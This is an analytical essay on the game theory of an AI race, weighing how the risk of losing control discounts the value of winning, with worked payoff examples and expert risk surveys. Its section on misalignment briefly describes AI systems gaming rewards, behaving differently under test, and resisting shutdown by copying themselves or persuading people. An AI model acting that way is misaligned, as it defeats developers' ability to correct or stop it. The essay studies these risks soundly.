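# Misalignment Risk as a Discount on the Value of Winning an AI Race

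## The argument and the ideas it needs

An AI race is a contest in which companies or states hurry to be the first to build a very powerful AI system. Discussions of such races usually start with the size of the prize, such as new markets, military strength, and perhaps lasting dominance. A smaller body of work starts with the possibility that the winner will be unable to control what it has built, in which case winning is worth less than it looks. If contenders recognize this, they may feel less pressure to move first.

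People who urge the United States to race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that these same assumptions imply the race is extremely dangerous, because it raises the odds of a great-power war, of losing control of the system and of damage to liberal democracy. All three are harms of racing, but losing control would also remove the benefit of winning.

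The question became practical in 2025 and 2026. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI*. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite OpenAI's August 2026 report on a hacking incident involving its agents as evidence that current systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

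### The argument in four steps

1. Whoever wins the race may lose control of the winning system.
2. Winning is therefore worth less than it looks.
3. The people who decide, in companies and governments, see this.
4. They are therefore less eager to move first.

Each step can fail separately, and the later sections test them in turn.

Developers may keep control of their AI systems. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to human existence or that it poses none. Even if the risk is real, it may reduce the value of winning only a little if the prize is big enough. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) claims, however, that winning has a negative expected value even for the victor, because a hasty winner will probably deploy an unsafe system before establishing control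 over it. That conclusion needs a high probability of failure or a very large loss, and each requires different evidence.

Leaders may also fail to see the danger. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) stress in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that states act on how bad they think losing control would be, regardless of how bad it would actually be. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers, who have no experience of superintelligence, to dismiss it as science fiction.

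A leader may also see the danger clearly and race anyway. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants raced in pairs and could choose Unsafe development, which was faster and paid more but carried a private risk to the person who chose it. Participants chose Unsafe frequently in every version of the game, including the one in which the private risk could reach 0.9. People playing an experimental game are poor stand-ins for a head of government, but the result counts against the view that pointing out the danger is enough to stop leaders from racing.

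In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) imagines several cities, each straining to drag a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. The fact that the other cities are pulling does not settle whether pulling is in anyone's interest. Grace complains that people who talk about an AI arms race go from observing that others are racing to assuming that racing is in their interest, without noticing the step.

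### Misalignment, loss of control and the systems at issue

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims other than those its developers intended. Similarly, a child who earns pocket money for a tidy room might push everything under the bed, which gets the reward without doing what the parents wanted.

Rendall and colleagues explain how the gap opens in AI. Developers often train systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. The reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. A second problem, which is harder to detect, is that reward depends on what a system does in training and gives developers little evidence of why it does it. Many different aims would produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour after release. Testing is of limited help, because the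 most advanced systems can often distinguish tests from real use and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly.

Loss of control is the further condition in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can no longer stop or correct it. If developers can still retrain a misaligned system or switch it off, they can fix the problem. The worry about very capable systems is that developers may no longer be able to switch them off. Almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that is still running, so a misaligned system would have reason to prevent a shutdown, for instance by copying itself elsewhere or persuading people to leave it on. It could do this without malice. Rendall and colleagues illustrate the point with the physicist Stephen Hawking's example of people who flood an anthill for a hydroelectric project but have nothing against ants.

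Writers on the subject usually have one of two kinds of system in mind. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in every field. Definitions vary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require AGI to equal the most competent humans in every cognitive field, whereas *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) requires that it can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. There is no agreed test for either kind of system, which matters when two governments are trying to judge how close each other is to building one.

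### What is at stake, and four letters for it

A first-mover advantage is what a contender gains just by arriving before the others. For example, the first trader to reach a street market can take the spot by the entrance. For AGI, Abraham and colleagues list influence over technical standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe the largest such advantage as a "strategic monopoly" on power, in which one state gains complete dominance over all others, including nuclear rivals.

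The prize for winning an AI race might be smaller than the competitors expect for reasons unrelated to losing control of the AI, since rivals could steal the system or build their own soon afterwards. The argument here is about how much the chance of losing control should reduce the value of a prize of any given size.

Answering that takes the idea of expected value, the average result of a gamble if one could repeat it many times. A raffle ticket with a one-in-ten chance of £50 has an expected value of £5. Suppose that one ticket in ten also obliges its holder to pay £30. The ticket is now worth £2 on average, although the top prize has not changed. (Nobody can run an AI race many times over, of course. Expected value is a way of weighing a single gamble, and reasonable people may want to be more cautious than the average suggests when one of the outcomes is irreversible.)

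Roussel and colleagues divide the possible endings of a two-country race into a safe win, a safe loss and a catastrophe. Three letters give their sizes, each measured against a world in which nobody has built the system, and a fourth gives the risk:

- **V**, the prize, is what a contender gains by being first with a system it controls.
- **L** is what a contender loses if the rival is first with a system the rival controls.
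- **D**, the catastrophe loss, is what a contender loses if whoever is first loses control.
- **q** is the probability that whoever is first loses control.

If q were zero, finishing first would be worth V. With a positive q, finishing first brings V with probability 1 − q and a loss of D with probability q. The discount is the resulting fall in the expected value of winning. It arises because the winner may miss out on the prize and suffer a loss as well. The loser's payoff also includes a possible loss of D, because D applies when either side loses control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that a state which loses control of its AI endangers all states, and the argument depends heavily on how far that is true.

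Published models use other letters. Abraham and colleagues write A and B for what the first and second country receive, and c for the shared cost of a risky system. Roussel and colleagues write W for the winner's advantage and C for the cost of an uncontrolled system. These do not match V, L, D and q one for one, so later sections translate them as they come up.

### How one side's choice depends on the other's

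A contender's best choice depends on what its rival does as well as on the value of finishing first. In game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, a best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what the other player is doing. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing course alone.

Roussel and colleagues illustrate both with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care most about being together. Whichever shop one friend goes to, the other's best response is to follow, so there are two equilibria. Game theory does not predict which one the friends will end up in.

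In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road are often in this position. Each gains customers by cutting its price if the other does not, and loses them if it fails to match a cut, so both cut their prices and earn less. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later named it. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately, and each has reason to betray the other, although both would do better if both kept silent. Promises don't solve the problem, because each player would gain by breaking one.

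In a coordination game, by contrast, each player does best to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races. Writers on AI also call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Reassurance can be enough to prevent a race in this game, because a player who is confident that the other will hold back has no reason to race.

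Much of the dispute over AI races is about whether the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then argue against it. Katzke and Futerman call the contest a trust dilemma, as does the LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. The answer depends a lot on how large q and D are relative to V.

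Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by being the first to strike or race ahead when tension is high. The term comes from nuclear strategy, where a country that can still retaliate after an attack gives its enemy less reason to attack. Bank deposits work in a similar way. When the state guarantees them, a rumour of trouble gives savers no reason to rush to withdraw their money. Without the guarantee, even a saver who thinks the rumour is false may rush to withdraw, because other savers might. Two rivals might restrain themselves in ordinary years and still lack crisis stability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state which expects its rival to gain a sudden and lasting advantage may turn to sabotage, or to attacks on data centres, while it still can.

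### The case for taking the gamble

The four steps look less compelling to a leader who expects to come second. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, wrote that months of delay on AGI could leave a country behind permanently. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the fear, an authoritarian state would use its lead to dominate the world, abolish free elections and establish lasting totalitarian control. On that view L is enormous and, like the loss from an AI catastrophe, irreversible. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a sole owner of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They think reasoning like that behind the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI.

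V may be very large. Supporters of racing expect AGI to cure diseases and raise economic growth, and every year of delay postpones those gains. A reader of the LessWrong post remarked that fast progress might even determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives far longer.

Restraint also requires some way to answer a rival who cheats. The post quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without firing them and can fire back if attacked. With AGI, he says, building and firing are the same act, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash thinks deterrence therefore fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". The post disputes the figure, but the asymmetry is a serious obstacle to restraint, since a betrayed country may have no chance to respond.

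Aschenbrenner even counted misalignment as a reason to race. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for safety work at the critical moment, while a country in a close contest could not. In the terms above, q would depend on who is ahead and by how much. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and that its government would choose to use the lead for safety. The second assumption seems weaker, because being ahead doesn't oblige a country to slow down.

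Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but concede that it may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. They find that certainty implausible, and they argue that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance. A leader who thinks the two are equally bad, and who expects the rival to race regardless, loses nothing by racing too, because staying out would already lead to the worst outcome.

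## Calculating what the prize is worth once the risk is counted

Take the simplest case, in which one contender builds the system and nobody else tries. The expected value of building alone is the prize minus the catastrophe loss, each weighted by its probability:

(1 − q)V − qD

If nobody builds, the contender gets zero. Building alone beats that only while (1 − q)V is larger than qD. A little algebra gives the risk at which the two are equal, which is the break-even risk, or q\*:

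q\* = V / (V + D)

Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, set out this calculation with different letters in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (August 2026). The post uses it to answer Hunter Ash, who put the threshold well above 50%. The formula gives exactly 50% only when D equals V, meaning that losing control would be as bad as winning would be good. Anyone who thinks the catastrophe is larger than the prize should have a threshold for building alone below 50%. A threshold well above 50% requires D to be smaller than V. At 75%, for example, D would have to be a third of V.

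### A worked example with two sides

Suppose V = 10, L = 10 and D = 90. The numbers are made up, and the units are arbitrary because only the ratios matter. The break-even risk is 10 / (10 + 90) = 0.10.

Suppose also, as Papenhausen does, that two sides are equally likely to be first if both build, that q is the same however many sides build, and that the first system to arrive settles the contest. A catastrophe costs both sides the same, which is a strong assumption in its own right. Each side then faces one of four results:

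- If neither builds, it gets 0.
- If it builds alone, it gets 10(1 − q) − 90q.
- If both build, its chances of winning 10 and losing 10 cancel out, which leaves −90q.
- If it holds back while the rival builds, it gets −10(1 − q) − 90q.

Here is what one side can expect at three levels of risk (own arithmetic):

| | q = 0.05 | q = 0.10 | q = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
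| It builds, the rival holds back | 5 | 0 | −10 |
| Both sides build | −4.5 | −9 | −18 |
| It holds back, the rival builds | −14 | −18 | −26 |

At a risk of 0.05, if its rival holds back, a side gets 5 by building and 0 by holding back. If its rival builds, it gets −4.5 by building and −14 by holding back. Building is better in both cases, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides build and get −4.5, although both would get 0 if neither built.

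At a risk of 0.20, a side that expects its rival to hold back gets 0 by holding back and −10 by building, so it holds back. If it expects its rival to build, it gets −18 by building and −26 by holding back, so it builds. This is a coordination game because each side does best by matching its rival. The game changes type at a risk of 0.10, where building alone is worth 0, the same as when both sides hold back.

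### Temptation and fear

L does not appear in the formula for q\* because the formula compares building alone with nobody building, and the rival wins in neither case. If L rises to 100 in the example, the break-even risk is still 0.10. Papenhausen uses this against Ash, since it means that fear of a rival's victory, however great, cannot turn the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

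L does affect how much it hurts to be the side that held back. At a risk of 0.20 and with L at 10, joining a race that the rival has already started is better than staying out of it by 8 points. With L at 100 the gap is 44, because staying out now brings −98 and joining brings −54. In general the gap is:

(1 − q)(V + L) / 2

D drops out because the catastrophe is equally bad for a contender whether or not it took part. The remaining gain from joining is positive for every q below 1. Even at a risk of 0.90, joining the race yields −81 and staying out yields −82. The discount can therefore remove the temptation to break a pause that the rival is keeping, but it cannot remove the fear of being left behind if the rival is building. Ash's worry about betrayal survives in this form. A country convinced that its rival was building would want to build too, whether the risk was 50% or 99%. How sure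 it must be of the rival's restraint is a separate calculation.

L can be smaller than V if, for instance, a contender thinks its rival shares many of its values and would not use victory very harshly. If L is 2, a mutual race is worth more than mutual restraint at any risk below about 4%, so neither side wants an agreement to hold back. Papenhausen calls this case deadlock.

The result that racing is always the best response to racing depends on the assumption that a second builder adds no danger. Rivals in a close race may well take less care than a lone builder. If a lone builder runs a risk of 0.05 and two racing builders run a risk of 0.20, a side that stays out while its rival builds gets −14 and a side that joins gets −18, so staying out is better. Building alone is still worth 5, however, so each side would like to be the only builder. Game theorists call this situation chicken, because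 each side hopes the other will back down. Papenhausen accepts a related exception in the comments under the post. If the loser's system could also escape control, then at high enough risk each side would prefer to hold back whatever the other did.

### Why a smaller prize is not enough

If a loss of control meant only that the winner missed out on the prize, much as a drug company gets nothing from a drug that fails its trials, D would be zero and building alone would be worth (1 − q)V. In the example, that is 9.5 at a risk of 0.05, 8 at a risk of 0.20 and 1 at a risk of 0.90. This value is positive whenever q is below 1, so a contender would do better by building than by accepting a world in which nobody builds.

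Real projects cost money, so a failure would leave the builder somewhat worse off than if it had never started. If the wasted spending comes to 1, the break-even risk is still 91%.

With D at 90, a risk q of 0.20 produces a discount of 20 points, enough to turn a prize of 10 into a loss of 10. The chance of missing the prize accounts for only 2 of those points, and the possible catastrophe accounts for the other 18. Any q above zero lowers the value of winning, but a leader could accept that and still consistently choose to race. Winning becomes unattractive only if a loss of control is likely enough and would leave the winner much worse off than in a world without the system.

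### What researchers think the risk is

The best-known surveys measure something slightly different from q.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

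AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys, collected another round of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the median answer to the same question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

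AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to the later survey and about one in ten replied, so the researchers who cared most about the subject may have been more likely to answer. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 round for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Portfolio adds that staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented in the later survey, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from.

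Several adjustments are needed before any of these numbers can stand in for q.

The survey question covers more than loss of control. It would also count human extinction caused by a terrorist group that used AI to design a virus, even if the AI did exactly what the group wanted. For a race between two governments, this biases the survey figure upward as an estimate of q. The question also leaves out accidents in which people lose control of a system and later regain it, which biases the figure downward.

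q and D must describe the same event. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, in which a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to be more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe there. Using that 10% as q with a D suited to human extinction would greatly exaggerate the danger.

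D can also be an average over several outcomes. Suppose four in five losses of control would be recoverable and do 10 units of harm, while the fifth would cause extinction and do 410. The average is 90, the same as in the example, and extinction accounts for 82 of it. An analyst estimating D should therefore spend most of the effort on the worst outcome, even if only a small share of failures would end that way.

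Another problem is that respondents estimated the overall risk, and some of them presumably doubted that anyone would build such a powerful system. Suppose a researcher puts the overall risk at 10% but sees only a 50% chance that anyone ever builds superintelligence. If all of the danger comes from superintelligence, that researcher's q is 20%. Two readers of Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, made similar points. One noted that much of the probability of survival comes from AI never becoming superhuman. The other suspected that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. A forecast that is low because it assumes a ban is not evidence that building the technology would be safe.

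Deadlines have the same effect. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The survey question has no deadline, so if Hubinger thinks superintelligence may take longer than a decade, his q is higher still. IDM also cites a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at nearly 3%, but that figure leaves out the disempowerment that the survey includes.

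It also matters whether a forecast assumes a race. On the Washington state channel TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the survey's median as roughly a 10% chance that AI kills everyone "if we keep building it". The researchers surveyed had not been asked to assume continued building, and their estimates covered disempowerment as well as death. Scher's version is closer to what a leader needs to know, but it can't be derived from the survey.

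The organisers of a public event at Harvard University tried to ask about unrestrained development by adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets to the 2023 question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% before the event. It is impossible to tell how much of the difference from the 2023 survey came from the extra word, because the audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk and more than two years had passed.

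Roussel and colleagues set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% in their model of two countries. They reasoned that forecasts of outright extinction are often around 5%, but that between 38% and 51.4% of the researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least a one-in-ten chance of disasters on this scale, and that an earlier survey had found a 31% risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes. The 15% is a judgement somewhere between those numbers, and none of the respondents gave it as the risk of racing in particular.

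### Which average to use

Opinions about the risk vary enough that the value of building alone depends on whether we use the median or the mean estimate. With V at 10 and D at 90, building alone is worth 0 at the 2024 median of 10%, which is the break-even risk, and −8.3 at the mean of 18.3%.

The mean is a better guide than the median for a leader who considers every respondent equally likely to be right, because each percentage point added to the risk q lowers the value of building alone by the same amount. One respondent who says 70% therefore counts as much as seven who say 10%. A leader who thinks the very high answers are careless or exaggerated has reason to move back towards the median. Hanania gives the quartiles of the same survey as 1%, 10% and 25% and complains that the field "can't agree on anything".

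Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates of the probability of "doom" that range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with some company heads at 10% or more. These estimates are not all of the same event, since "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other catastrophe.

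An analyst who asks a chatbot for q will get a steadier answer, but probably not independent evidence. Kauk asked 241 language models the survey question. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks they were probably mostly reproducing an average of what people had written.

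The builders of the first atomic bomb faced a similar decision, because some of them feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Papenhausen recalls that they calculated before the test that the probability was small. AI developers have no comparable calculation. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

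Testing a range of values for q, perhaps from 1% to 25%, makes more sense than defending a single one. If a leader would make the same decision across the whole range, the disagreement among experts does not affect that decision. Whether the decision stays the same depends on D.

### How bad a catastrophe is compared with a win

The break-even risk depends on the ratio of D to V. If both double, it stays where it is. This is how it moves, with V kept at 10 (own arithmetic):

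| D divided by V | Break-even risk | Building alone at q = 0.05 | Building alone at q = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9 | 6 |
| 9 | 10% | 5 | −10 |
| 99 | 1% | −40 | −190 |

Papenhausen considers a ratio of 9 conservative, because the catastrophe would mean the complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction. Papenhausen also finds a ratio of 99 plausible, and at that ratio a 1% risk would be enough for mutual restraint to hold.

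That may be right, but it is a judgement about values, which surveys of AI researchers cannot settle. A head of government who cares mainly about the next election, or about the country's position over the next twenty years, might see the end of humanity as only somewhat worse than a humiliating defeat.

At a risk of q, the catastrophe must be at least (1 − q) / q times as large as the prize before building alone stops being worthwhile. This threshold is 3 times the prize at a risk of 25%, about 5.7 times at 15%, 19 times at 5% and 99 times at 1%. Half of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave answers between 1% and 25%, so their answers imply thresholds ranging from 3 to 99 times the prize.

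Few leaders could state such a ratio if asked. It may be easier to ask what risk of catastrophe they would accept for an otherwise certain win if the alternative were that nobody built the system. Someone who would accept 10% but no more has a ratio of 9. The choice of alternative matters because the officials Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind, who might tolerate a double-digit risk, were comparing it with a rival's victory. Their tolerance mostly reflects the size of L and is weak evidence of how D compares with V.

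### Could the prize be as large as the catastrophe?

A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that the value of winning (V) might equal or exceed the harm of a catastrophe (D). A catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, but a winner could use the resources of the entire reachable universe for whatever it valued. If V and D are equal, the break-even risk goes back up to 50%, and Ash's figure starts to look reasonable.

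The break-even risk depends heavily on what would happen if nobody built the system. Suppose a future with a safe superintelligence is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and a future in which nobody builds the system is worth something in between. V is the gap between that middle value and 100, and D is the gap between it and 0. The break-even risk is then the share of the best possible future that humanity would miss by not building.

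If people could eventually reach 90% of the best future without the system, V is 10, D is 90 and the break-even risk is 10%, as in the example. If they could reach only 10% of it, V is 90, D is 10 and the break-even risk is 90%. The size of the future therefore does not strengthen the case for racing, because extinction would forfeit that future too. The case for racing also requires that superintelligence is the only good way to reach that future and that waiting would close it off, which the objection does not establish.

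The same reader's point about a leader's own lifespan is stronger. Suppose a leader cares only about their own lifespan, has 20 years left and expects 200 if safe superintelligence arrives soon. V is then 180 years and D is only 20, so the leader should accept a risk of up to 90%. Most leaders also care about their children, their reputations or their fellow citizens, which would lower the figure, but it might still be well above what the public would accept.

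This reasoning works much better against a permanent ban than against a pause. If the leader has a nine-in-ten chance of living through a pause, and safe superintelligence would follow it, pausing is worth about 180 years of life. Building immediately is worth more than that only if the risk is below about 10%. Papenhausen doubts that most government officials think about life extension when making decisions on AI, but allows that the heads of AI companies might. The reader replied that leaders will start considering life extension at about the same time as the risk of extinction, since both follow from taking superintelligence seriously.

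### Whether "nobody builds" is a realistic alternative

The calculation assigns a value of zero to a world in which nobody builds the system. Critics can reasonably object that no such world is available, and the break-even risk changes if the actual alternative is worth more or less than zero.

A pause might be worth more than zero, because most proposals for restraint would allow development to resume once researchers knew how to keep control. Suppose that a pause eventually led to safe systems whose benefits were worth 5 to each side. Building alone would then be attractive only if it were worth more than 5, which in the example requires a risk below 5%, half the previous break-even risk.

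A pause between two governments might also be worth less than zero, because someone outside it, such as a company in a third country, could keep building. Suppose that if both governments hold back, this company has a 10% chance of getting there first, with the same risk of losing control, and that either government could prevent this by building at once. The break-even risk then rises from 10% to about 12%. It rises to 25% if the company's chance is 50%, and to about 68% if it is 90%. If the company is certain to get there first, no risk below 100% justifies holding back (own arithmetic).

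The figures rise slowly at first and steeply later, so a pause can be worth keeping even if it is not perfectly enforced. A small chance that someone builds the system despite the pause makes little difference to a leader who puts the risk of misalignment at 20%. But that leader would have good reason to abandon a pause that left out a country or company with a 50% chance of building the system by itself.

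## Checking who bears the loss if control fails

The break-even risk assumes that a contender can avoid the catastrophe by holding back. But if a rival will build anyway, holding back may not prevent it. This problem appeared in the previous section's example, where D did not affect the choice between joining a race and staying out of it.

The most serious objection to the argument, from Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), depends on who bears the loss. If losing control would hurt winner and loser equally, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy. Suppose two hungry campers in a dry forest have one match between them. Whoever strikes it gets to cook, but if the forest catches fire, both are in danger. A camper who is certain that the other is about to strike the match protects nothing by refusing to strike it.

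### The same loss in both payoffs

Tan, a finance researcher, models two sides that each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy ends the contest. The model needs two new letters: I is the cost of deploying, which the first mover cannot recover, and S is the share of the prize that goes to the loser. Tan also writes π for the chance that the system is aligned, which is 1 − q here. The payoffs are then:

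- Deploying first: (1 − q)(1 − S)V − qD − I
- Being beaten: (1 − q)SV − qD

The term qD appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a contender compares them to decide whether to go first. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Tan also expects S to be close to zero, since whoever controls AGI would dominate everyone else. If S is zero, going first is better than being beaten whenever (1 − q)V is larger than I.

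Suppose I = 10, D = 1,000, q = 0.2 and V = 100 (again, made-up numbers). On average, deploying first gains 80 from the prize and loses 200 from the possible catastrophe and 10 from the deployment, for a total of −130. Being beaten gives an average of −200. Going first is better by 70, although both sides would have 0 if neither deployed. If D were 10,000, the totals would be −1,930 and −2,000, so going first would still be better by 70 (own arithmetic).

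Tan describes the loser as giving up its sovereignty, but in the formula the loser's payoff from a rival's safe win is never below zero. Including L, the loss from a rival's win, strengthens the objection. A contender then goes first whenever V + L exceeds I / (1 − q). In the example, an L of 12.5 would be enough to make a contender deploy a system worth nothing to it, just to stop its rival from winning.

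### The suicide region

Tan compares three thresholds for the value of the prize. Above the preemption threshold, a contender does better by going first than by letting its rival go first. Above the break-even threshold, its payoff from going first is greater than zero. A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who adds up both sides' payoffs, would deploy only above a third, higher threshold, because the planner counts the catastrophe once for each side.

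| Threshold | Formula when S = 0 | D = 1,000 | D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | I / (1 − q) | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Break-even | (I + qD) / (1 − q) | 262.5 | 2,512.5 |
| Social planner | (I + 2qD) / (1 − q) | 512.5 | 5,012.5 |

(Own arithmetic, with I = 10 and q = 0.2.)

Tan calls the gap between the preemption and break-even thresholds the suicide region. A contender whose prize is worth between 12.5 and 262.5 expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway, because it expects to lose more if a rival beats it. A larger catastrophe raises the break-even threshold but not the preemption threshold, so it widens this region and makes racing worse in expectation without weakening the incentive to race.

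The planner's figure is probably too low, because Tan's planner considers only the two contenders. If a catastrophe also caused a loss of 1,000 to each of eight other countries, the planner's threshold would rise to 2,512.5 (own arithmetic), but the preemption threshold would not change.

Tan finds the model consistent with the United States and China speeding up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning about extinction. This is weak evidence for the model, because leaders who thought the risk was tiny would have behaved the same way.

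Two slips in the May 2026 draft need correcting, although neither undermines the main result. Tan derives a condition for the suicide region to exist by setting the preemption threshold below the break-even threshold, but the condition printed in the draft contains V, which appears in neither threshold. Working through the same inequality gives:

D > SI / [(1 − 2S)q]

When S is zero, the right-hand side is also zero, so any catastrophe loss, however small, opens the region. If the loser kept a fifth of the prize, D would have to exceed about 17 in the example. Tan also defines the size of the region as preemption minus break-even and states that this grows with D, but that difference is negative and falls as D rises. Break-even minus preemption does grow, by 0.25 for each point added to D in the example.

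### The part of the discount that survives

The preemption threshold does rise with q, from 12.5 at a risk of 0.2 to 20 at 0.5 and 100 at 0.9, because a contender that is likely to lose control is less likely to collect the prize. In Tan's result, the loss from catastrophe drops out of the calculation, but the possibility of winning nothing remains.

That remainder is weak, as it was in the previous section when D was zero. With V at 100 and I at 10, a contender would still rather go first than be beaten as long as the risk is below 90%. People who expect AGI to bring lasting dominance think V is enormous compared with the cost of switching the system on, so on their assumptions almost no level of risk would stop them.

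If Tan is right, a leader can accept every estimate of q and D in the previous section and still race. Better evidence about the danger would not help much, which is a harsher conclusion than the usual complaint that leaders do not take the danger seriously.

### What happens if the rival might hold back

Tan's conclusion rests on comparing going first with being beaten by a rival who is certain to deploy, does so immediately, and has the same chance of losing control. Tan acknowledges this when contrasting the model with the prisoner's dilemma that Abraham and colleagues built at RAND, where both sides choose whether to accelerate. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and the opponent accelerates by default.

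The certainty is easy to relax. Let r be the probability that the rival deploys if a contender holds back, and let S and L be zero for the moment. Holding back now brings −rqD instead of −qD, because there is some chance that nobody deploys. Deploying is better only when:

(1 − q)V − I > (1 − r)qD

Tan's result is the case in which r is 1, where the right-hand side is zero. If r is 0, the condition becomes the break-even threshold. For values of r in between, D affects whether the condition holds. In the example, the left-hand side is 70 and qD is 200, so deploying is better only if r is above 0.65. A contender that gives its rival an even chance of holding back (r = 0.5) should hold back too, since it would get −100 by waiting and −130 by deploying.

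Fear of the rival's victory lowers the switching point. If L is above zero, the left-hand side becomes (1 − q)(V + rL) − I. The table gives the probability of the rival deploying above which a contender does better to deploy (own arithmetic):

| D | L = 0 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 96.5% | 93% |

As the catastrophe gets larger, a smaller chance that the rival would hold back is enough to make waiting the better choice. With D at 10,000 and L at 0, a 5% chance is enough. Tan is right that the size of the catastrophe stops mattering when the rival is certain to deploy, but a very large catastrophe can still make waiting the better choice when the rival is only nearly certain to deploy.

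Some of the builders of the first atomic bomb faced a version of this problem. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reports that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. He later settled on a limit of about three chances in a million that the explosion would destroy the Earth. By the formula in the previous section, someone with that limit puts D at over 300,000 times the prize. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that a similar worry contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb. Memoirs written after a defeat are unreliable, but if Speer's account is accurate, an American who assumed Germany was certain to pursue a bomb would have overestimated r.

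The result also depends partly on Tan's other assumption, that the rival deploys immediately. In the model, the chance that a system is aligned rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose that holding back means the rival deploys later, after more safety research. If the risk of misalignment had fallen from 20% to 13% by then, the average loss from being beaten would be 130, the same as from going first now. On Tan's learning curve, that reduction takes about 27% more research time (own arithmetic). If the delay adds more than that, holding back is the better choice even when the rival is certain to deploy eventually.

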